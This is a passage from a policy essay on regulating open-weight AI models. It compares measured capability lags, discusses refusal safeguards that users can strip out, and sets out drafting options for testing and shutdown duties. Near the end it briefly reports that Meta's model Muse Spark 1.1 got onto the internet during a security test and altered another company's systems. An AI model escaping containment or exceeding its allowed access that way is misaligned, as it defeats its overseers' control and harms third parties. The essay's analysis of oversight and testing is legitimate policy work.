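The marginal risk in this example is real, but the browser's maker can reduce much of it more directly than the model's developer can. Other cases differ. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. Open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and the models already in circulation could not be recalled.

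Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They concluded that research at the time couldn't establish how much risk open models added. That conclusion was fair for models such as Llama 2, but it has little bearing on the models of 2026.

Under this method, if ten labs publish equally capable models, each can point to the other nine and say that its own release adds no risk, even though the ten together add a great deal. This weakness matters for legislation, and SB 1047 avoided it by excluding other covered models from what counted as existing sources of dangerous information. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps also don't weigh risks against benefits or deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

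### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 adds

Researchers now regularly measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. They take the best open model, find the earliest closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

| Who measured it, and when | What they measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
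| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's July figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, some of which normally require ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. On one network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it used few networks. The networks also had no defenders, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

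AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again. Both put open models well under a year behind. A few months can still make a large difference when models improve quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

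The evidence on safeguards is less reassuring. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. In joint testing by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work.

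These results partly reflect choices by Z.AI and Moonshot. An open-weight developer can train a model to refuse such requests, although that would stop only people who didn't bother to remove the training.

The newer evidence therefore changes the 2024 conclusion about hacking. Open models can now cheaply do work that would worry a security team. None of these tests measures how many attacks actually occur or how many a closed provider would have stopped, so the size of the marginal risk remains uncertain.

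### Time to prepare, or only delay

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before open models with similar skills appear. Whether a rule that lengthened the lag would make people safer depends on how long this work takes.

Suppose open models match a dangerous closed model after 6 months, and a rule holds back their release for another 3. If everybody starts preparing on the first day, the period without an adequate defence is the time the defence takes, minus the head start:

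| Invented defence | Time it takes | Exposed without the rule | Exposed with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a software fix | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing old hospital computers | 9 months | 3 months | 0 |
| Developing and distributing a vaccine | 36 months | 30 months | 27 months |

In the first case, the rule adds nothing because the defence would be ready anyway. In the second, it solves the problem. In the third, it shortens the period of exposure by only a tenth. For dangers like the third, a short delay is a poor substitute for keeping the ability out of published models.

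The calculation makes two assumptions that favor the rule. The first is that defenders can use the closed model from the start, which a hospital with two computer technicians may be unable to do. The second is that every developer obeys. If a lab beyond the law's reach publishes a similar model after 6 months, defenders don't get the extra 3 months, but the developers that obeyed still bear the burden. The open models that are best at hacking currently come from China, so this is a serious objection to a delay that one country imposes alone.

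The lag between closed and open models also can't be used to predict when open models will catch up. AISI warned that its estimate can't be used to predict whether they will repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### The July letter and the replies

The Trump administration talked of restricting open weights in July 2026, after the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Nvidia organised the industry's open letter in reply, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3, including Meta, Hugging Face and Arcee.

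The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue against prohibition. They say defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed if one failed. They want safeguards that respond to demonstrated harms. That approach is sensible when a company can withdraw its product, but risky with open weights, because by the time harm is demonstrated it may be too late to contain the model.

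Most of the signatories would also gain commercially. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that more open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips. Replit builds products on other companies' models and would get cheaper, more adaptable ones. OpenAI may want to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer.

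Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models. But OpenAI, which publishes some weights but mainly sells closed models, signed the letter within days, while Anthropic did not.

In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated banning such models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals. But he wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thought those tests should be used to determine whether open models are riskier.

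Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, a capable model might let somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. This is a stronger argument against the letter than any based on hacking, because defenders against hacking can use the same model to repair their software. It is still a prediction, and Amodei treats it as a question for testing to settle.

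Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, because it sells access to closed models and has published no weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say extra scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Masnick, writing for Techdirt (2026), objects to another of Amodei's proposals, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Masnick argues that the crackdown would add nothing to safety, because tests would catch a dangerous model however it was made.

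Amodei's main reason for the crackdown is to stop China from overtaking the United States, so Masnick's objection does not fully address that goal. Slower distillation might also lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. But it would be a clumsy way to gain that time, because it would hurt cheaper rivals whether or not their models were dangerous.

Masnick also warns that compulsory testing can become a barrier that only large companies can clear. The computing itself needn't be expensive. AISI's 70 short tasks allowed five attempts each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 875 million tokens. At the rate AISI estimated for GLM-5.2's network tests, that would cost about $400. But writing good tests and interpreting the results takes scarce experts, and a legal requirement would add paperwork. Masnick's warning therefore applies more to elaborate procedures than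 to testing itself. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, which would remove most of the burden on small labs.

Anthropic itself had made a marginal-risk argument in June. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, the company replied that the capability in question was widely available elsewhere, including from GPT-5.5. The Next Web notes that this resembles the letter's argument. The resemblance is only partial, because OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5 or switch it off.

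### More testing before release, fewer impossible duties after it

The evidence supports asking more of open-weight releasers before publication, because they can't undo a serious mistake afterwards. It is reasonable to require stronger evidence of safety for publishing a very capable model than for offering it through an API. Tests should also measure what the model can do without its safeguards, because some users will run it without them.

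The same facts don't support a duty to recall every copy, monitor every user or keep every derivative safe. A recall would be more useful for a more dangerous model, but it would still be impossible once the model is published. Because releasers can't comply with such a duty, it amounts to a ban on publishing, and under the three-step test its supporters would need to show why stricter testing wouldn't work as well.

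| Fact about published weights | What it can justify before release | What it can't justify afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall every copy | Stronger evidence of safety | A duty to shut down other people's copies |
| The developer can't see most use | Tests that assume some users are malicious | A duty to monitor every user |
| Users can remove safeguards | Tests without the safeguards | A duty to keep safeguards in every derivative |
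| Many users keep old versions | Longer testing for flaws | A duty to correct every copy |

A duty that applies before release can also be impossible to meet. Harris proposed a pause on open releases until removing a model's safeguards would cost nearly as much as training a similar model. AISI found that the safeguards that remain after an open release are often easy to reverse, so few developers could meet that standard today. The pause would block harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

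A limit on what the model can do once its safeguards are removed would be easier to justify. A speech-transcription model would pass, and one that could help an amateur make a virus would fail unless its developer removed that knowledge. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which may be one way to make open models safer. Hedlin wants the US government to promise to pay labs that produce open models meeting set performance and safety standards, which would help small labs afford the work.

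## Ways to draft the same duty with less uneven effect

Legislators can reasonably aim for stricter tests before release and no impossible duties afterwards, but the wording of the rule determines who can comply. Drafters in other fields have faced similar problems, and each of their techniques relieves a particular burden but weakens the rule somewhere.

### Limiting the duty to what the developer knows and controls

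The simplest change is to leave out copies that a developer can't reach and facts that it doesn't have. SB 1047 eventually covered shutdown only for models "controlled by the developer", and California's SB 1000 requires a provider to act only when it knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking. A general version might read:

> A developer that knows a copy under its control is causing serious harm must stop that copy within 24 hours.

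The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, also limits how far a company must trace its products. If the authorities ask, a company must name the business that supplied it with a product, but it must give the names of businesses it supplied only "where available". An open-weight releaser could meet a similar duty even if it could name very few of the businesses it supplied.

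Slater wants legislators to follow this principle generally, without exempting open developers as such. The principle removes impossible duties, but it also leaves out the copies that are hardest to stop. A company could exploit it by switching off its logs, leaving reports unread, or moving its servers to a sister company and saying it no longer controls them.

Drafters can close most of these loopholes by counting an affiliate's copies as the developer's own, requiring a working address for reports, and treating the developer as knowing whatever is reported to it. The last rule has a precedent in a California law on age signals for apps, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). Under that law, an app developer that receives a signal about a user's age counts as knowing that age, even if the developer wilfully disregards the signal.

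### Stating the outcome and allowing different means

A rule can name a result and let each company decide how to reach it:

> A developer must ensure that its model, in any form in which people can use it, does not give a non-expert serious help in making a biological weapon.

If a rule doesn't prescribe one method, an API provider could comply by filtering requests, and an open-weight releaser by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers to ensure that security updates can fix flaws in their products, but doesn't prescribe one way of delivering them. The authorities presume that a company complies if it follows an official European standard, but it can also use other methods.

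The drafters have to choose an outcome that both open-weight releasers and API providers can reach. An open-weight releaser cannot meet a requirement that "no copy runs after 24 hours", for example. A vague outcome is also harder on small labs, which have to pay somebody to work out how much they must do to comply. A published standard saves them most of that expense.

Developers could game such a rule by choosing tests that make their models look safe. For example, a releaser might report only that its model refused 1,000 dangerous requests. The words "in any form in which people can use it" are meant to prevent this by requiring the developer to also test the model with its refusals removed.

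### Testing before release

Other duties can move to the time when every developer still has full control:

> Before publishing a model's weights, a developer must test the exact file it will publish, with and without its safeguards, and must not publish it if the tests show a serious danger to life.

In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the federal government set criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights become widely available. EU law applies the same reasoning to genetically modified organisms. A company needs an environmental risk assessment and official consent before releasing one, because nobody can collect the seeds once they have spread.

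A releaser can meet this duty without tracing anybody, but the rule provides no remedy for dangers missed in testing. For example, somebody may find a new fine-tuning method six months later that brings out an ability nobody had seen. The duty is also expensive for small labs, which must pay for the tests before they know whether anyone wants the model.

A dishonest developer could test a weaker version than the one it publishes. Regulators could prevent this by recording the tested file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Anybody could then check that published weights match the tested file, but only the provider and its inspectors could check a closed model.

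### Placing the duty on whoever can perform it

A host, a deployer or a modifier can often do what the original developer can't:

> Anyone who runs a model for other people must be able to stop it within 24 hours. Anyone who modifies a model and supplies it to others must test the behaviour the change affects.

The Cyber Resilience Act divides duties by role. A manufacturer that builds free software into its product must check that software, fix any flaw it finds and tell the software's maintainers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. Hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself make the host a supplier.

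The test for modifiers is harder to apply to AI models than to most products. A firm that replaces a lock knows which part it has changed, but fine-tuning a model on legal documents can also make it less likely to refuse requests about weapons. Regulators would probably have to list a few dangers that every modifier must test for.

This technique doesn't cover people who run a model only for themselves. It also moves the cost to hosts and deployers, some of them smaller than the original developer. Companies could exploit it by using contracts to pass the duty to a firm with no assets, so the law should bar transferring the duty by contract.

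### Scaling duties by size or phasing them in

Size thresholds address fixed costs. The state laws on frontier AI use a line of $500 million in revenue, and US law requires calorie counts on menus only from restaurant chains with at least 20 locations. A clause can also reduce a duty for small firms without removing it:

> A developer with less than $50 million in yearly revenue may report its test results on a two-page form and need not hire an auditor until two years after this Act takes effect.

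Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small firms can use a simplified form for technical documentation and pay lower fees for official assessments. They still have to send a first warning about an exploited flaw or a severe incident, but they face no fine for missing the deadline.

Lighter treatment for small labs doesn't help a large open-weight company with copies it can't control. That treatment should cover paperwork, fees and audits but not the safety tests themselves, since small labs can make dangerous models too. Legislators could require the tests immediately and delay only the audit, so nobody could publish untested weights during the grace period. Counting affiliates together, as the state laws do, stops companies from splitting up to stay below a threshold.

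### Full exemption: California's age-signal law

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, subjected volunteers to a duty that its drafters had designed for companies like Apple. According to CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025), operating system providers must ask for a user's age at account setup and send apps a signal that gives an age range. The law originally defined a provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system on a general-purpose device. It takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

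Operating systems based on Linux are free to copy and change, and volunteers or small non-profits maintain many of them. In a May letter explaining their difficulty with the law, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote that most of these systems have no central user accounts and that people download them without giving any personal data (EFF, 2026). The projects often have little or no revenue and no lawyer. One had already responded by blocking all Californian users.

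Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, amended it through a second bill, AB 1856. The bill changed in stages:

1. By April it applied the duty only to systems with an account-setup feature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) explains that this left out systems that don't or can't provide one.
2. In May, before the Assembly passed the bill by 68 votes to 1, it gained an exclusion for freely licensed software. An "operating system provider" no longer included anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software".
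3. The Senate removed a plan to extend the duties to browsers and websites. The final text also left out software components that nobody offers as a separate app, which protects people who contribute code to somebody else's product.

EFF dropped its opposition in July, and the governor signed the bill on September 10, 2026. Tom's Hardware had expected the exclusion to cover most mainstream Linux systems, including Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu. The account condition alone might not have exempted them, because many Linux systems ask for a username during installation even though no company holds the account.

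The exclusion still has problems. EFF pointed out that it is unclear what happens when a company builds an open-source operating system into a commercial product. For example, the Steam Deck handheld games console combines a Linux system with its maker's closed games store. A company could also publish most of its system under a free licence but keep the few essential parts closed.

The words "operating system or application" are also too broad. Read literally, they exclude any company that distributes even one freely licensed app, including Microsoft. A court would almost certainly reject that reading because it would defeat the law, but the drafters could have avoided the question by writing "distributes *that* operating system".

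The exclusion weakens the law's protection only slightly, because most children use systems from Apple, Google or Microsoft. Slater defends it, arguing that a central age-checking mechanism is a poor fit for decentralised projects, and notes that Colorado took a similar approach. He warns that winning such changes takes legal and technical expertise, which many small projects lack.

An equivalent clause for AI would be short:

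> "Developer" does not include a person who publishes a model's weights under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and pass them on.

Exempting open-weight models would relieve their releasers of every burden, but it would give up far more protection than the age-signal exclusion does, because the most capable open models could be among the most dangerous. A similar exemption already exists. Tech Brew reports that the White House's framework for reviewing models before release covers only closed ones. An article in Tech Policy Press objects, citing Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that this is no reason to test it less rigorously. The objection is right, because a developer that expected to fail the review could avoid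 it by publishing the weights. An exemption for AI therefore needs a limit on what the exempt models can do.

### When an exemption leads a developer to close its model

An exemption for open models also needs a definition of "open". Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, studied how the definition affects what developers publish. Like Laufer's game about safety rules, theirs has a developer and a specialist that adapts its model:

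1. A regulator sets an openness threshold *t*, between 0 (closed) and 1 (everything public), and a penalty *p* for any model below it. The penalty stands for the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt.
2. The two companies agree on the developer's share *s* of the revenue from a closed model.
3. The developer chooses how open to make its model, or doesn't release it at all.
4. The specialist improves the model's performance from *a* to *b*. Openness makes this cheaper, but the specialist then pays more of the cost of running the model.

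Revenue equals the final performance *b*. As the developer opens its model, it loses its share of the revenue and gains reputation, worth *e* per unit of performance. It pays more to document and release the model, and less to run it for customers, which costs *c* per unit. Qiu and colleagues find that the developer closes the model completely if

*p* < *t*(*sb* + *a* − *eb* − *cb*).

The bracket is the net cost of full openness, or lost revenue plus the cost of release, minus the reputational gain and the savings on running costs. If the penalty is smaller than the part of that cost needed to reach the threshold, the developer would rather pay the penalty than comply. A stricter definition of "open" raises the threshold, so it can lead developers to pay the penalty and be less open than they would have been under a looser one.

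The formula uses the same value of *b* for open and closed models. In the game, though, an open model also gets better because the specialist works on it more. The following results include that improvement and come from the game's profit functions, with starting performance at 0.1, the developer's share fixed at half, *e* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.01.

| Threshold | Penalty | Profit if closed | Profit if it meets the threshold | Developer's best choice |
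|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.034 | Close the model and pay |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.034 | Open it to 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.029 | −0.017 | Close the model and pay |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | −0.011 | −0.017 | Release nothing |

With the penalty at 0.02, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the developer close a model it would otherwise have opened. Raising the penalty as well drives the developer out of the market. This suggests that requiring developers to publish their training data to qualify as open source under the EU's AI Act could backfire, since the exemption frees them only from some documentation and from appointing a representative.

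The game measures openness on a single scale and has only one developer, so it can't show how competitors would react. It also assumes openness is generally good and leaves out the danger of publishing a capable model. It can help legislators decide how much relief to offer for openness, but not which models should be open.

### A lighter category: the open-source software steward

Legislators can create a category between full duties and none. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out free software that its makers don't monetise. But commercial products depend on much of that software, and organisations such as foundations maintain it. The Act calls such an organisation an "open-source software steward" if it gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. According to *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience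 Act* (Rybczynska, 2025), companies can also be stewards if they support a project without directly commercialising it.

A steward must cooperate with the authorities and have a documented security policy that covers how developers handle flaws. It must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for developers. The authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, explains that in return, a steward can't give the software the CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. The article on stewards applies from December 11, 2027.

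An AI law could borrow the idea:

> An organisation that publishes a model's weights and earns nothing from the model is an open-weight steward. It must publish its test results, keep an address for reports, and warn known hosts of serious dangers.

That would suit a university but not Arcee, which sells API access to a model whose weights it publishes. Dropping the condition about earnings would help Arcee, but companies could then claim the lighter duties for models that support a large business. The Cyber Resilience Act guards against this by treating software as commercial if its maker intends to monetise it, for instance through a platform that sells other services. A company might still give its weights to a friendly foundation, so drafters would have to look at who benefits.

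The comparison with software has a more serious weakness. When a software steward has light duties, the company that builds the software into a product still has full ones and is responsible for the product's security. But a criminal can download an open-weight model and use it to design a weapon without any such company being involved. An open-weight steward should therefore have to meet the same test for extreme dangers as everybody else, and be fined if it doesn't.

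### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions:

> A developer that tested its model to the official standard before release, and warns known hosts within 24 hours of learning of a serious danger, is not liable for harm done by a version that somebody else modified.

US copyright law has given websites a safe harbour since 1998. Among other conditions, a site that hosts users' files must promptly remove infringing ones when a copyright owner notifies it, but it doesn't have to monitor every upload. For an open-weight releaser, a safe harbour would replace unpredictable liability with a list of tasks. People injured by a modified model couldn't then recover damages from the releaser, and may find that nobody else can pay. A developer could also complete every task while ignoring a danger it knew the standard test missed, so the protection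 shouldn't cover known dangers.

The conditions also have to fit the duty that causes the problem. AB 1043 already protected operating-system providers that made a good-faith effort to comply, but only from liability for wrong signals and for what app developers did with them. It gave no clear protection to a volunteer project that couldn't send a signal at all.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal of October 2026 uses a safe harbour to get more models published. The leading American labs want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats such as theft and the copying of their models by distillation. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring such work. The Manhattan Institute would attach conditions. A lab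 that claimed the protection would have to:

- release open-weight versions of its models that are capable enough to be useful,
- do so on a predictable schedule, and
- release each one only after it had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are occasional and impossible to plan around. Its proposal requires evaluation at a point when it can still be useful. But the trade does not reduce any of the burdens on labs that already publish weights. A small lab would get better models to build on, but it would also have to compete with free models from the richest companies in the industry.

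Labs could exploit the conditions too. A company that disliked publishing might release a model that barely counts as "capable", or might not try hard to pass the evaluation, since a model that fails stays closed. Legislators could suspend the protection after repeated failures, but that would put pressure on evaluators to approve dangerous models. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) rejects the premise that labs need an exemption and calls their request for one a ruse. If the labs can already cooperate legally, they have little reason to publish models in return for an exemption.

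### Shared and subsidised tools

Governments can also make a duty cheaper without changing it:

> The agency shall provide a free set of safety tests and, for developers with less than $50 million in yearly revenue, the computing power to run them.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration funds free, confidential advice for small businesses, separate from its inspections, so an owner can ask about a hazard without risking a fine. The Cyber Resilience Act lets EU countries support testing for small firms. It also lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to certify the security of free software, and companies that use the software can pay for the certificate. The same arrangement would suit open-weight models, because a cloud company that earns money from a popular model could pay to have it tested.

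This technique keeps the safety standard the same for everyone, though taxpayers or customers have to pay for it. It doesn't help with duties that are impossible to meet. Developers who all use the same tests will also miss the same dangers, and a developer can train its model on questions it has already seen so that the model passes. The agency would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

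### Three versions of the 24-hour clause

These techniques can repair the clause "A developer must be able to disable every copy of its model within 24 hours." One version limits the duty to what the developer knows and controls:

> **Control and notice.** A developer must be able, within 24 hours, to disable every copy of its model that it controls, withdraw its own downloads, and ask every company it knows is offering a copy to stop.

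An **open-weight releaser** can comply by closing a web page and emailing the companies it knows offer the model, however many people have downloaded it. A **small lab** can prepare the emails in advance and arrange for its cloud company to switch off its API at night. An **API provider** has the same duty as before, except that it no longer has to disable stolen copies. The public loses protection from private copies and from hosts that ignore the request. As under SB 1047, a company can escape most of the duty by publishing its weights.

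Another version puts the duty on whoever is offering the model:

> **Operator's duty.** Anyone who runs a model for other people, or offers its weights for download, must be able to stop doing so within 24 hours of an order from the safety agency.

The releaser is now responsible only for its own page and servers, and hosts must obey the order rather than consider a request. The duty also covers modified versions, whoever made them. A small lab with an API still needs the same night-time arrangement, and so does a small hosting company that had no duty under the original clause. Little changes for a large API provider. Private copies keep running, as do copies on foreign sites that the agency can't reach. The agency also has to find the hosts. It can search for exact copies by fingerprint, but a quantised copy has a different fingerprint, and somebody can upload it under a new name.

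The last version moves the decision to the time before release and gives developers a choice:

> **Test or shutdown.** Before offering a model in any new way, a developer must either show through tests with the safeguards removed that the model cannot give serious help with a mass-casualty attack, or be able to disable all copies except stolen ones within 24 hours.

An open-weight releaser can publish a harmless model after a simple test and never has to recall it. If the model has a dangerous ability that the rule covers, the releaser has to remove it before publishing. The rule doesn't apply to models that are already public. A small lab has to pay for tests if it wants to publish weights, but it can skip them if it sells only API access and has an off switch. A large API provider will usually choose the off switch. If it later wants to publish the weights, it has to run the tests first,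 because publishing is a new way of offering the model.

This version has no remedy for a published model whose danger the tests missed. A dangerous model on an API could also do harm until somebody notices, and for up to 24 hours after that, so this version needs a separate rule on safeguards for hosted models.

| Version | Open-weight releaser | Small lab | API provider | Protection it gives up |
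|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | Impossible after publication | Night cover for an API; impossible for published weights | Easy, except for stolen copies | None on paper |
| Control and notice | Easy | Easy with help from its cloud company | Easy | Private copies and uncooperative hosts |
| Operator's duty | Easy | Easy, but small hosts gain a duty | Easy | Private copies, foreign hosts and copies the agency can't find |
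| Test or switch | Possible for harmless models; bars dangerous ones | Must pay for tests to publish weights | Easy | A remedy when tests miss a danger |

The last two versions work best together. The tests keep the most dangerous models from being published, and the operator's duty lets the agency cut off most casual use of a model that passed by mistake. A determined person with a private copy could still run it, but the original clause wouldn't have stopped that person either.
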